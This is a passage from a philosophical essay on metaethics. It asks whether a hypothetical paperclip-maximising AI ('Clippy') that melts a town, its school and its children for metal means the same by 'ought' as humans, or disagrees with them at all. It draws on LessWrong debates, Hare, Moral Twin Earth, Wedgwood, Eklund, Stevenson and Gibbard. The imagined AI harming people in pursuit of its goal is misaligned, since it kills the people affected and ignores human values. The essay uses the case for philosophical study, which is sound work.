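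Ann and Ben may still have reason to care about the label. Chalmers points out that whether a community counts an act as torture or terrorism can seriously affect its attitudes, even when a philosopher could resolve the question by distinguishing senses of the word. The phrase "a morality of its own" also has a connotation, because it invites comparison with foreign languages and customs, and people don't think of a foreign language as mistaken. A resident who accepted the phrase might start to feel that fairness required hearing Clippy's side, even as the furnaces were heating up. So Ann could agree with Ben about every fact and still argue with him about what "moral" ought to mean, which can be a serious question.

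### Does "right" merely lack a pull for Clippy?

For Clippy and a resident, the result depends on the kind of Clippy. The borrower, which uses "should" to mean clippy-should, says the town should be melted down, and the resident says it shouldn't. Once we bar the word "should", each accepts what the other says about the paperclips and the deaths, so their dispute looks verbal so far.

The knower uses "right" and "wrong" as the residents do, and would agree that the town ought not to be melted down. The claim that only the pull is missing describes this version of Clippy. But a dispute over a sentence requires one party to assert it and the other to reject it, and here nobody rejects it. If the claim is true, then Clippy and the resident have no dispute about what is right, verbal or otherwise.

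Clippy and the resident would still be in conflict over the furnaces even if they agreed on what every word meant, whereas James's debaters had nothing left to dispute once they had sorted out their words. Stevenson called a clash between what people want or approve of a "disagreement in attitude", and philosophers differ over whether such a clash is enough for a moral disagreement.

Barring the moral words also shows that their connotations explain rather little of the difference between humans and Clippy. Suppose somebody tells the resident, in neutral language with no moral words, that the furnaces will reach the school on Thursday, when two hundred children will be inside it. She is horrified. Clippy, given the same description, considers only how much iron the children contain. Replacing "cur" with "dog" removes the contempt, because the contempt came with the word. But if we replace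 "It would be wrong to melt the school" with a description of what would happen, most of the pull remains, because the resident is moved by the prospect of the children dying. So it seems more accurate to say that different facts move humans and Clippy than to say that one word has different connotations for them.

That may not cover every case. A resident might care very little about the strangers on the far side of the river and yet refuse to help melt their houses, purely because she thinks it would be wrong. The moral judgement itself then seems to motivate her. If this kind of pull is part of the concept of wrongness, so that nobody could fully have the concept without feeling it, then it isn't colouring either, because colouring is the part of a word's effect that we can remove without changing the thought.

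The resident might also complain that we have barred what she was trying to say. She wanted to tell Clippy not only that people would die, but also that their deaths are a *reason* not to melt the town, or that they *count against* melting it. A strict test would bar these expressions too, because they are so close to "ought", and she would have no way left to make her point. Chalmers allows for cases like this. He argues that some concepts are primitive, and that people can have a real dispute involving such a concept even when they can't restate the dispute in more basic terms.

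If "ought" expresses a primitive concept, Clippy and the resident could still disagree after we have barred all the words and they have fallen silent. Clippy might accept every fact about the deaths but deny that those facts give it a reason to do anything, and the resident could think it mistaken about that. If "ought" only sums up facts that we can state in other ways, they have nothing left to disagree about. We can't find out which view is correct by barring words, because the resident will run out of things to say either way.

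### Definitions and theories

Wei Dai thought that people on LessWrong trusted this kind of test too much, and invented two decision theorists to show how it could go wrong. They are discussing Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a person may take either one box or two. A says it is rational to take both, and B says it is rational to take only one. They then agree not to use the word "rational". A explains that causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, and B explains that evidential decision theory recommends taking one. Since each knows what both theories recommend, they congratulate each other on never having disagreed. But they did disagree, and they would still choose differently if offered the boxes.

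Muehlhauser replied that A and B had at least found out what they agreed about, and that their remaining disagreement must be about something else, perhaps which choice was most likely to fulfil the agent's desires. His critics objected, asking why fulfilling the agent's desires should be the standard, and why the most *likely* way of fulfilling them should be best. They wanted a neutral statement of the question, but each new phrase seemed to be another theory of what is rational. Muehlhauser also reported that when he got people to play the game with "morally good" in real life, they most often realised that they didn't know what they meant by it, unless they were theists.

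A commenter in the thread about Clippy had made a similar complaint about moral words. Somebody had proposed that when people judge an act moral, they are trying to work out what they would prefer if they had no personal stake. The commenter called this one of the better *theories* of morality but denied that it was a definition, because it is a substantial claim that people could reject while still understanding the word. If everything a person believed about morality were part of their definition of it, people with different beliefs about morality could never disagree, and the same would be true of any other subject.

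The proposer, a programmer, asked what could define a function other than its contents. The commenter gave sorting as an example. A programmer can specify a sorting function as one that puts a list in order, and there are many ways to write one. Someone who knows the specification can tell when a program sorts incorrectly. If the program's contents were the definition, it could never sort incorrectly, because whatever it did would count as sorting.

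Wei Dai thought that "morality" was more like "fire" than like "sound" in the story about the tree. Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and later chemists showed that burning things combine with oxygen. The two groups shared the concept of fire and disagreed about what fire is, even though their accounts had almost nothing in common. If a defender of phlogiston had retreated to saying "By 'fire' I mean the release of phlogiston", he would have been wrong about what he meant, and he would have made a real dispute look like a verbal one.

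Muehlhauser didn't see what it would mean for people to share a concept of morality while disagreeing about its most basic properties. Wei Dai was reluctant to define "same concept", but suggested that two people might share a concept if it connects to their other concepts in roughly the same way, or plays about the same role in their thinking. Another commenter gave the example of a chemist who thinks of gold as the element with atomic number 79, and his aunt Joan, who thinks of it as the shiny, heavy, valuable stuff in certain pieces of jewellery. It would be strange to conclude that they can't disagree about whether her ring is gold.

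The fire example is persuasive about humans, but it is harder to apply to Clippy. The chemists offered rival theories of the same fires. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant offer rival accounts of what the residents are talking about when they say that melting the town is wrong. Clippy offers no rival account. It doesn't claim that the residents have been talking about paperclips all along, and it would know that such a claim was false. For the comparison to work, Clippy's standard and human morality have to be rival answers to some more general question, such as what to do. Wei Dai's remark about a concept's role in thinking gives this idea some support, since clippy-should guides Clippy's choices in something like the way that "should" guides ours. Yudkowsky denies that there is any such question.

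### Is Clippy like a creationist?

Someone in the thread asked how "Clippy knows what is moral but doesn't care" differs from "The creationist knows what I believe but doesn't care". We usually say that creationists are wrong about the age of the earth, rather than excusing them as people who understand geology but aren't moved by it. Why not also say that Clippy is wrong about morality?

The reply was that we first have to say what Clippy's false belief is supposed to be. One commenter suggested using the letter M for a long list of things that humans value, including life, happiness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and justice. If the English word "moral" means "promotes M", there are three things Clippy might believe:

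| What Clippy believes | Its mistake |
|---|---|
| "Moral" is the English word for "leads to the most paperclips" | A mistake about English |
| "Moral" means "promotes M", and making paperclips is the best way to promote M | A mistake about cause and effect |
| "Moral" means "promotes M", and making paperclips doesn't promote M | None |

A dictionary would correct Clippy's mistake about English, and seeing a town without bridges or roof beams should correct its mistake about cause and effect. Neither correction would save the town, because Clippy never cared about M. An agent that melted towns because it believed that paperclips made people happy would stop when it learned the truth, but that agent would be trying to help people, not maximise paperclips. The creationist differs from a Clippy that makes neither mistake because he falsely believes that the earth is a few thousand years old.

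One participant thought that creationists might be closer to Clippy than they seem, and mentioned the story of a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible, and when they propose to listen for its breathing, he says it is silent. He always has the right excuse ready, so some part of him must know that they would find nothing. A creationist who could predict every result in geology would be in much the same position. But he would still be asserting something false about the earth, whereas Clippy needn't assert anything false about the town.

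Critics of the reply objected to its definition of "moral". One said that the word roughly means "what one should do", and asked whether we would be happy to define *truth* as "the earth is five billion years old, etc." Even a perfect list of truths wouldn't tell us what it is for a statement to be true, and someone who had memorised the list might still lack the concept. In the same way, Clippy might know everything on the list M and still be wrong about whether it *should* promote those things. Defenders of the reply answered that Clippy knows what it should do but cares only about what it clippy-should do. Another response was to ask the critic what "should" meant, and the critic complained that such requests for definitions would never end.

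The critic's objection to the definition is good, at least against the table. The table shows that Clippy makes no mistake *if* "moral" means "promotes M", and the critic denies that "moral" means this. But the critic hasn't yet shown that Clippy has a false belief about what it should do, since the definition of a paperclip maximiser doesn't require it to have any beliefs about that.

The creationist and Clippy also differ in practice. Someone who rejects evolution will tend to make bad predictions, for instance about how quickly bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. If he is a doctor who wants his patients to live, he will do worse by his own standards. Clippy predicts bacterial resistance, steel prices and the residents' behaviour as well as anyone could, and it gets its paperclips. An unusual goal doesn't in general make an agent wrong about any fact.

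A commenter tried to strengthen this with Aumann's agreement theorem. Under the theorem, two ideal reasoners with the same prior probabilities can't have different current estimates if those estimates are common knowledge between them. Such reasoners couldn't knowingly go on disagreeing about the age of the earth, but no similar theorem makes agents with different goals adopt the same one. Someone else pointed out that the theorem assumes a shared prior. If every rational agent can have its own utility function, it isn't clear why we should expect them all to have the same prior.

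A partial answer is that experience can count against a bad prior. An agent that starts out almost certain that the earth is young will keep finding rocks it didn't expect, and nothing comparable happens to an agent that starts out wanting paperclips. But this answer assumes that a mistake must show up as a failed prediction, and moral realists have never claimed that moral mistakes must do so. It also wouldn't help Clippy's defenders to add that no argument could change its mind about what to pursue, because a creationist whom no evidence could persuade would still be wrong about the age of the earth.

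## Could the paperclip maximiser mean the same by "ought" as we do?

Clippy could be wrong about what it should do, as the creationist is wrong about the age of the earth, only if it has some word or thought that means "should". The LessWrong debaters gave it a separate word, "clippy-should", which assumes that Clippy means something else. Suppose instead that thousands of copies of Clippy work together while a linguist listens. The copies all want the same thing, so they have no motive to deceive one another. Before each job, they apply the word we have been writing as "clippy-should" to one of the available actions, and then they carry out that action. The linguist could translate the word as "ought" or as "leads to the most paperclips". Tersman (2009), in *Attributing Moral Judgments*, presents the best-known thought experiments about moral meaning as versions of the linguist's problem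 of when it is appropriate to translate strangers' words with our own ethical terms.

### The missionary and the cannibals

The English philosopher R. M. Hare described such a case in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary with a grammar book lands on an island of cannibals, whose word for "good" happens to be "good". He finds that they call a man good if he is bold and has collected unusually many scalps. They are puzzled that he calls people good for being meek and gentle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare stipulated that both sides use the word as a "general adjective of commendation", even though they agree on very few examples.

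Hare concluded that the primary function of "good" is to commend, and that moral disagreements are more like clashes between commands than conflicts between beliefs. His example was a missionary who calls people "good" when they are something like meek and gentle, and cannibals who call people "good" when they are rich in scalps. If the word only described people, the missionary could say that the chief was not good, the cannibals could say that he was, and everyone could be speaking truly. Explaining what each side meant would then end the argument. Hare thought that the argument would continue, because the two sides would still disagree about whom to admire and what sort of person to become.

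The cannibals count scalps much as Clippy counts paperclips. On Hare's theory, the linguist must look at how the copies use their word. When one copy tells another that it clippy-should light the furnace, it is directing the other to light the furnace. Hare's test for whether a direction is moral is whether the speaker accepts it in every relevantly similar case, including those in which she would be the one to suffer. Clippy passes easily, since it would agree to be melted down if the metal in its casing would make more paperclips than it could expect to make by surviving. Hare knew that people of this kind would pass his test, and he called them fanatics. His example was a Nazi who was willing to die if he turned out to be Jewish.

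So on Hare's theory clippy-should translates as "ought", and the residents have a moral disagreement with Clippy. Some philosophers would take this as a reason to reject the theory. Philippa Foot argued in the late 1950s that commending something isn't enough to make it a moral matter. If somebody told us that clasping one's hands three times an hour was a good action, we wouldn't understand him until he connected it with some human benefit or harm. The same seems to be true of making paperclips.

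### From water to goodness

Hare's argument assumes that a word can't refer to the same thing for two groups who apply it very differently. This is plausible if we interpret people charitably, by choosing the referents that make most of what they say true. A charitable linguist would translate clippy-should as "leads to the most paperclips", because nearly everything the copies say with it would then be true, whereas translating it as "ought" would make many of their claims about what to do false. But charitable interpretation rarely allows a whole community to be badly wrong about morality, and moral realists wanted a theory that allows this more often.

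They found a model in the philosopher Hilary Putnam's work on words such as "water". Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different compound from H2O that looks and tastes the same. In 1750, before modern chemistry, an Earthling and her twin would have described what they called "water" the same way. Putnam argued that the Earthling's word still referred to H2O and her twin's to XYZ, because those were the liquids their communities had been drinking and talking about.

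Richard Boyd, an American philosopher of science, extended this idea to "good" in 1988. On his theory, a word refers to a property if that property regulates how people use the word, so that what they say with it tends to become approximately true of the property over time. This happens as people check cases, defer to experts and pass on what they have learned, though they can make serious mistakes along the way. Boyd suggested that a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life, regulates our use of "good". If so, the missionary and the cannibals could be talking about the same thing, and at least one side could be wrong about it.

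On Boyd's theory, clippy-should means "leads to the most paperclips", because the number of paperclips an action leads to regulates the copies' use of the word, and better information only makes them more accurate about that number. The knower, the version of Clippy that uses "ought" as the residents do, learned the word from them. Whatever property regulates the residents' use of "ought" therefore also regulates the knower's, through them, so the two words refer to the same thing. Boyd's account of reference doesn't require the knower to care about that thing.

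### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, two American philosophers, published an objection to Boyd in 1991. They imagined Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "good", "right" and "wrong" much as we do. The twins reason about well-being with these words, usually act on the resulting judgements, and disapprove of actions that they call wrong. But, as Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, recounts, they feel guilt more intensely than Earthlings and sympathy less intensely. Because of this difference in temperament, properties that fit a deontological theory, which tells people to follow certain rules even when breaking them would do more good, regulate the twins' moral words. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that consequentialist properties, such as maximising happiness, regulate ours. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

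1. If the causal theory is true, a community's moral words refer to the properties that regulate its use of them.
2. A consequentialist property regulates the use of "right" on Earth, and a deontological property regulates it on Moral Twin Earth.
3. So, if the causal theory is true, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets.
4. In that case, an Earthling who says that killing one innocent person to save many is right does not contradict a twin who says that it is not right.
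5. But they do contradict each other, and they are talking about the same thing.
6. So the causal theory is false of moral words.

The fifth premise rests on intuition, and a comparison with water supports it. Once a visitor to Putnam's Twin Earth learns that the local liquid is XYZ, she stops insisting that "water" is H2O there. But when a consequentialist visitor to Moral Twin Earth learns which property regulates the twins' use of "right", she still thinks they ought to maximise happiness. Horgan and Timmons believe they can construct a similar planet that raises the same problem for almost any theory that identifies moral properties with natural ones.

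If they are right about Boyd, we lose one quick proof that clippy-should doesn't mean "ought". It doesn't follow that it does, because the twins resemble us in ways that Clippy does not:

| | Cannibals | Twin Earthers | Clippy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding action | "Good" commends, and so helps to direct choices | Judgements of "right" usually lead to action | Clippy-should settles every choice |
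| Blame and guilt | Hare's story leaves this open | Guilt is stronger than ours | No guilt, and blame only as a way to get paperclips |
| Argument with others | They can argue with the missionary about whom to admire | They can argue with Earthlings about what is right | Copies argue about means, and Clippy argues with humans only when it pays in paperclips |
| Overlap in content | Little | Considerable | Accidental, as when the town has a wire mill |

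Clippy's word guides action more reliably than "ought" guides humans, but Clippy does much worse than the twins on the other features. Elliott and Isserow's *Moral Kombat* describes a planet whose inhabitants call an action "right" only if it involves significant cardiovascular activity, and say that "obligatory" actions promote fat loss and longer life. We would probably conclude that they are talking about exercise. Yet if they also felt crushing guilt after a day on the sofa, shunned the unfit and would sooner die than miss a session, we might be tempted to say that they had a bizarre morality of fitness. So strange content may not be enough to stop a word from being moral. But Clippy also feels no guilt and doesn't sincerely blame anyone, and few people, if any, would be as sure that Clippy means "ought" as they are that the twins do.

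### Is the imagined planet a good test?

Most replies to Horgan and Timmons defend the realist against the twins, but several are also relevant to Clippy. Merli (2002) argues in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* that the example is no longer convincing once it is fully described. The twins' practices must differ from ours, or the same property would regulate both. If the difference is small, the realist can reply that utilitarians and Kantians on Earth differ widely but are presumably still talking about the same thing. If it is large, we are less sure that the twins mean what we mean. We can picture a series of planets, each with less guilt, less concern for well-being and more concern for metal than the one before, until the last is full of paperclip maximisers. Somewhere in the series "right" stops meaning right, though our intuitions about the middle planets are probably too weak to show where.

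Neil Levy also thinks the story leaves out too much. In *Moore on Twin Earth* (2011), he argues that the twins either agree with us after all or are not making moral judgements, depending on what explains the difference between them and us. For example, the twins might have a strict rule against sacrificing one person for many only because, on their planet, every exception has led to a blood feud. They might then share our more basic concern for people's lives. Clippy's difference from us can't be explained this way, because it would melt the town even if it agreed with the residents about every consequence. By Levy's standard, Clippy seems to make no moral judgements when it uses clippy-should.

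In Merli's second argument, both planets reason about morality for as long as they usefully can. By stipulation, the Earthlings end up as consequentialists and the twins as deontologists. By then the Earthlings would have considered everything that could be said for the twins' theory and rejected it. According to *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, they would also deny that the twins meant the same by "right" as they did, and we should trust their judgement over our first impression because they are better placed than we are. Merli suspects that such a split is unlikely, because views that mix consequentialist and deontological elements tend to collapse under scrutiny, which leaves few stable views for moral reasoning to end with. This may be true of creatures that start out much like us. But it can't be true of all possible agents if making paperclips counts as a moral theory, because Clippy's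 theory is stable and no amount of reasoning will bring it nearer to ours.

A related defence of Boyd relies on the condition that people's use of a word must be capable of leading them towards the truth. In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen argues that if the two planets' opinions would converge through further reasoning, and not by luck, the same property very likely regulates both words, and Boyd can agree that they share a reference. If the opinions would stay apart even without bias or self-interest, at least one planet is failing to get closer to the truth about goodness. Its word must then play a different role, or its people must have started from worse beliefs or be using worse methods. In each case, Väyrynen argues, it is no longer obvious that the planets are talking about the same thing. Clippy is an extreme case of non-convergence, because it causes many good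 and bad outcomes but nothing it learns about them changes how it uses clippy-should.

J. L. Dowell questions the use of these intuitions. English speakers have some authority over what English words apply to, so it makes sense to ask them whether XYZ would be water. In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2014), she argues that they have no such authority over an imaginary language that nobody speaks, so their feeling that the twins' "right" means the same as ours is weak evidence about either word. Her objection applies equally to a reader who feels sure that clippy-should does *not* mean "ought". If she is right, surveys of what people say about alien minds tell us little about what the aliens' words mean. The linguist would do better to start with a general theory of meaning that works for ordinary languages and apply it to Clippy.

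Freiman instead proposes that "good" works like "big". A big ant and a big elephant have no size in common, because each is big for its kind. On this view, a morally good human is good as a human being, and natural facts about human beings determine what that involves. The twins are human beings too, so the same standard applies to them, whatever their theories about it. Clippy isn't human. The residents could call it a good paperclip maximiser, just as they might call a lens or a wrench good, but this gives them no standard in common with Clippy by which to tell it to stop.

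### When the words differ but the beliefs still conflict

Elliott and Isserow accept, for the sake of argument, that the Earthlings and the twins refer to different properties. They defend analytic naturalism, the view that a moral word refers to whatever natural property best fits the role the word plays in folk morality. Folk morality is the network of principles behind ordinary moral thought. If the twins have a different folk morality, their word "obligatory" may refer to a different property. Horgan and Timmons would say that an Earthling and a twin arguing about charity are then talking past each other. Elliott and Isserow reply that the two may mean different things by the word and still have conflicting beliefs.

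In one of their examples, a man says it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and a woman is horrified. It turns out that in his language "conscious" means "able to speak". They have misunderstood each other, but discovering this hardly settles the argument, because he still thinks it is permissible to torture anything that can talk and she still thinks it isn't.

Similarly, an Earthling who calls giving to charity obligatory will normally believe that there are especially weighty reasons to give that have nothing to do with self-interest. The twin, whose "obligatory" has a similar place in his thinking, will deny this. The idea of a weighty reason is not specifically moral, so the two can share it even if they share no moral concepts. Folk morality connects with other beliefs in similar ways on the two planets, but their inhabitants approve of different actions, so Elliott and Isserow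 expect many such conflicts.

It is much harder to find a disagreement between Clippy and a resident. Clippy doesn't need to believe that paperclips provide especially weighty reasons, or that self-interest and duty differ. Elliott and Isserow suggest that an agent's pragmatic reasons depend on its own preferences and goals. If so, a resident could agree that Clippy has an excellent pragmatic reason to melt the town. They would disagree if she added that it has a weightier reason of another kind to spare the town and Clippy denied this. But Clippy can deny it only if it has the concept of a reason. Elliott and Isserow think an agent could have that concept without any morality. They describe an imaginary society of purely self-interested people who weigh pragmatic reasons against reasons for belief, and so understand what they ought to do all things considered. A Clippy that thought this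 way might have an "ought" too, though not a moral one.

They also reject the charge that communities with different folk moralities could never understand each other. Someone who knows how her own moral words relate to one another and to the rest of the world can also understand a theory in which those relations are different. Otherwise, she couldn't disagree with her own community's morality. So Clippy could learn exactly what the residents mean by "ought", just as the residents easily understand "clippy-should". This doesn't settle whether one of Clippy's own words already means the same as "ought".

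### A word for what to do

Merli's third argument separates "morally right" from what he calls "the last ought before action", the judgement that settles what one is going to do. A person can think a holiday would be financially crazy and go anyway, and she can think giving away her savings is morally right and still wonder whether to do it. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* points out that some people might settle every such question by considering beauty or their own interests. They would have moral failings but would not obviously be incoherent. Merli is a realist about moral rightness and an expressivist about the last ought. The twins and the Earthlings may mean different things by "right", but they still endorse incompatible answers about what to do. He thinks Hare was partly right about endorsement, but wrong to think we can identify moral claims without looking at their content.

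On this view, clippy-should is a poor translation of "morally right" but a much better translation of the last ought, because once the copies have judged what they clippy-should do, they have nothing left to decide.

Ralph Wedgwood, in *Conceptual Role Semantics for Moral Terms* (2001), tries to explain how a word's role in decisions could also determine what it refers to. For example, we understand "and" if we follow certain rules, such as inferring "It is cold" from "It is cold and wet", and the meaning of "and" is whatever makes those rules reliable. Wedgwood suggests that evaluative words have similar rules, which lead from a judgement to a preference or plan. In a simplified version for "ought", someone who judges that she ought to leave is thereby committed to planning to leave. If she fails to plan to leave, through weakness or panic, she is irrational. On this view, "ought" refers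 to whatever property actions have when it is correct to plan to do them.

The SEP lists this theory among those that realists have adopted in response to Moral Twin Earth. On this theory, the twins' word refers to the same property as ours because it has the same role in planning, so either they or we are wrong about which actions have that property. The SEP also mentions a worry that realists might be inventing a theory of reference just for moral words. Wedgwood can answer that words such as "and" already seem to get their meanings from their roles.

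If clippy-should has this role, it translates as "ought", and the result is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's. When Clippy concludes that it ought to melt the town, it is making a claim about which plans are correct, and a resident who denies that claim disagrees with Clippy. If sparing the town is the correct plan, Clippy has made a mistake, even though it knows every fact about steel and paperclips. However, the theory does not guarantee that the residents are right. To determine who is right, we would need to know what makes a plan correct, and Yudkowsky would ask whose standard of correctness we are using.

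Clippy-should does not have this role. A human steel trader can use the word as fluently as the LessWrong debaters do. When she says that Clippy clippy-should buy scrap on Monday, she is predicting what it will do, and she would not be irrational if she made no plans to help. So planning can't be part of the word's meaning. The judgement leads Clippy to plan because Clippy wants paperclips, just as "This train goes to Leeds" leads someone to plan if they want to go to Leeds.

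The copies would have an "ought" in Wedgwood's sense if they had a further thought, "This is the thing to do", and always applied it to whatever led to the most paperclips. One sign of this would be that a copy could understand the question "This leads to the most paperclips, but is it the thing to do?", even if it answered yes every time. The definition of a paperclip maximiser doesn't require it to have this further thought. A chess program can score every legal move and play the highest-scoring one without thinking about which move it *ought* to play, and Clippy could choose its actions in the same way.

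### Could two words for what to do refer to different things?

Suppose the copies do have such a thought. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), the philosopher Matti Eklund asks whether two communities could have words that play exactly the same role in deciding what to do but refer to different things. In that case, Clippy and humans would both use "ought" to settle what to do, but Clippy's word would refer to whatever leads to the most paperclips and ours to something else. The resident who says the town ought to be spared and the copy that says in its own language that the town ought to be melted would then both be speaking truly.

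If the resident asks which of the two words she *ought* to use, she is using her own word, and the answer may well be that word. If Clippy asks the corresponding question with its word, the answer is Clippy's word, because using it leads to more paperclips. Eklund takes seriously the thought that there is a further question about which word is the right one to live by, and that neither of them has managed to ask it. This possibility is especially awkward for realists who want reality itself to favour one way of acting, rather than just wanting some sentences containing "ought" to be true.

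These realists could avoid the problem if sharing a role guaranteed sharing a referent, as it does on Wedgwood's theory. But "I" has the same role for Bob and Sally, yet refers to a different person for each. If "ought" is like "I", Clippy and the residents can share its role and still be talking about different things. Some realists instead borrow an idea from the American philosopher David Lewis, that words tend to refer to more fundamental properties, even ones they fit only roughly. For this to make Clippy wrong, Clippy's "ought" would have to refer to the property of being what one ought to do, even though it fits "leads to the most paperclips" perfectly.

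Elliott and Isserow think their argument about charity also works for communities that differ over every normative word, including "reason" and the all-things-considered "ought". If two normative theories connect with the non-normative world in similar ways but recommend different actions, they probably require incompatible things to be true of that world, so at least one of them is partly wrong. This argument might help with twins who had a rival theory of how reasons, feelings and behaviour fit together, but it helps much less with Clippy, because we have supposed that Clippy agrees with the residents about every ordinary fact, including how they feel and what they will do.

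If Eklund's scenario is possible, the linguist has no fully satisfactory translation of "ought". Suppose a resident shouts "You ought to stop!" at the furnaces, and what she says is true. If the linguist translates "ought" with the word the copies use to settle what to do, the true sentence becomes false. If she instead uses a longer phrase that refers to what the resident's "ought" refers to, the copies will agree that the sentence is true but keep melting the town.

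## Can two agents disagree without meaning the same thing?

The linguist's trouble with "ought" matters less if people can disagree without contradicting each other. When the resident shouts "You ought to stop!" and the copies go on feeding the furnaces, she and the copies are obviously at odds, whatever their words mean. Some philosophers think that being at odds in the right way is enough for a moral disagreement. If so, Yudkowsky was wrong to require that both parties talk about the same thing and that somebody could be mistaken about it. But these philosophers have to explain what the right way is, because a fox and a farmer are at odds over a hen, and nobody thinks they disagree about morality.

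### Choosing where to eat

*A Normative Theory of Disagreement* (Bex-Priestley and Shemmer, 2017) retells C. L. Stevenson's best-known example, in which two people are discussing where to go for dinner together. One wants Chinese food and the other doesn't. Even if they have all the same beliefs about the restaurant, including its prices and how good the noodles are, it is natural to say that they disagree about where to eat. Stevenson called this a disagreement in attitude, by which he meant that two people have opposed attitudes to the same thing and at least one of them has a motive to change or question the other's attitude.

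Most moral arguments involve beliefs as well as attitudes. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Chapter Summary*, a short guide to one of Stevenson's essays, explains why he thought attitudes nonetheless controlled the argument. They determine which beliefs are relevant. If the second diner objects to the expense, the prices matter and the age of the building doesn't. Attitudes also determine when the argument ends, which is when the two people favour the same restaurant. Science can settle disagreements in belief, and this often brings the attitudes together, but Stevenson saw no guarantee that it would.

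In the town without a wire mill, the residents and Clippy still have opposed attitudes to the melting, and the residents want to change Clippy's, so they disagree in attitude. This is true of the borrower, the knower and the predictor, because Stevenson's definition doesn't require either party to use a moral word.

Unfortunately, Stevenson's definition also covers people who only want the same scarce thing. In the sixteenth century, Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V both wanted Milan. Kant repeats a joke in which Francis says that he and his brother Charles are in perfect harmony, since what Charles wants, he wants too. Each opposed the other's having the city and had a motive to change the other's mind, so they fit the definition. But suppose that neither thought he had any right to Milan, and that each admitted he would have done the same in the other's place. They could then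 have fought over the city without disagreeing about anything in the sense that interests us.

Stevenson could accept this. He held that moral disputes involve disagreement in attitude, which doesn't imply that every disagreement in attitude is a moral dispute. But then we learn little about Clippy by calling the conflict a disagreement in attitude, since Yudkowsky never denied that the agent and the residents want different things and may fight.

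### Planning to be somebody else

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard has a version of expressivism that does better with Milan. He starts from disagreements that survive when the parties have no facts left to dispute. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) points out that two people could agree on the whole of empirical science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought. The one who is wrong needn't be ignorant of nature, confused about the concepts or bad at logic. Gibbard draws on an argument of G. E. Moore's that he considers powerful and calls the "What's at issue?" argument. If "worth wanting" simply meant "pleasant", then Sidgwick's opponents would be denying that pleasure is pleasant, and there would be nothing at issue between them.

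Gibbard answers that the issue is what to do. To judge that fleeing is the thing to do is to decide to flee or, if the danger is only imaginary, to plan to flee in that situation. People make such plans even for situations they could never be in. If Francis judges that Charles ought to give up Milan, he is planning to give it up in the imaginary case where he *is* Charles, with Charles's army, debts and desires. The imagined situation has to include being Charles. Otherwise Charles could reply that each of them was planning only for himself, so their plans didn't clash.

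We can represent this with pairs $\langle w, h \rangle$, where $w$ is a complete way the world might be and $h$ is a complete plan, which settles what to do in every possible situation, including that of being each person. An agent's factual beliefs rule out some of the worlds, and its judgements about what to do rule out some of the plans. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of pairs that two agents have not ruled out, they disagree when the sets have no member in common:

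$$A \cap B = \varnothing$$

Suppose both kings know all the facts, so only one $w$ is left. Francis has ruled out every plan on which Francis gives up Milan, and Charles has ruled out every plan on which Charles gives it up. Both can still accept the plan "If you are Francis, fight for Milan, and if you are Charles, fight for Milan", so they do not disagree, although they are at war. If Francis also judges that Charles ought to withdraw, he rules out that plan too, and the kings disagree because no plan is left that both accept.

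A resident who judges that Clippy ought to spare the town is planning to spare it in the case where she is Clippy. The plan is odd, since as Clippy she would care only about paperclips, but people can make plans like this. A man can decide that if he were a heroin addict he would not rob his mother, even if he suspects that he would. Clippy plans to melt the town, so it and the resident disagree, whether or not any of Clippy's words means "ought". Another resident might think, "If I were a paperclip maximiser, I'd melt the town too," and still fight to stop it. She and Clippy, like the two kings, are in conflict but don't disagree.

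This assumes that Clippy makes plans in Gibbard's sense, which is uncertain for the same reason that we can't be sure a chess program thinks about what it ought to play. It is even less clear that Clippy makes plans for what to do if it were somebody else. If neither Clippy nor a pencil maximiser makes such plans, one complete plan could have each of them make its own product, and Yudkowsky would be right that the two don't disagree about anything.

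We can also ask why it matters that two agents' plans don't fit together. One person who plans both to spare the town and to melt it has made a mistake, because she can't do both. But if she plans to spare it and Clippy plans to melt it, each may be consistent. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, argues that expressivism does not live up to its promise to solve the problem of disagreement. Gibbard's best response is probably to start from disagreements within a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* mentions that Stevenson, too, recognised the moral problems of a single uncertain person. Someone who drops on Tuesday what she planned on Monday has rejected her earlier plan, not just come to differ from her earlier self. Gibbard thinks that we can reject other people's plans in the same way.

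This is most convincing when we are thinking something through together. A resident has reason to listen to a neighbour who would let the foundry keep its child workers, because he may have noticed something she missed, and she might adopt his view. Nobody in the town considers adopting Clippy's plan, and Clippy studies the town's only to find out where the roadblocks will be.

### War, coins and shared projects

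A LessWrong commenter suggested a blunter test for disagreement, which is whether both sides would feel justified in starting a war over the issue if it were important enough. The commenter thought they would feel this even if they agreed about what Alice should do by Alice's standard, what Bob should do by Bob's, and so on for everyone on Earth. To the commenter, that seemed to be "a pretty real disagreement".

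A critic replied that amoral individuals who agree on every fact also go to war, to seize resources or to make paperclips. The critic also questioned our feeling that a war must involve a disagreement. Persuading an enemy is safer than fighting him, so evolution might have given us an urge to argue even when there is nothing to argue about. If the feeling is reliable, that could be because humans share one morality, and a moral war starts only when at least one side has applied it wrongly. The critic could also imagine fighters who knew that they agreed about everything and shook hands before trying to kill each other.

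The first commenter answered that Clippy and a scissors maximiser agree on all the facts only if we leave out moral facts, and that the argument was about whether moral facts exist. That is true, but the war was supposed to be evidence of a real disagreement, and it can't be if a war without a real disagreement would look the same. The commenter also asked why anyone who agreed with Clippy would need to fight it, and the answer was that Clippy is dangerous.

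Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "justified". A resident who fights Clippy probably thinks she is justified. Clippy has no such belief about itself, and it doesn't resent her when she blows up a furnace. So if feeling justified is the sign of a disagreement, only the resident shows it.

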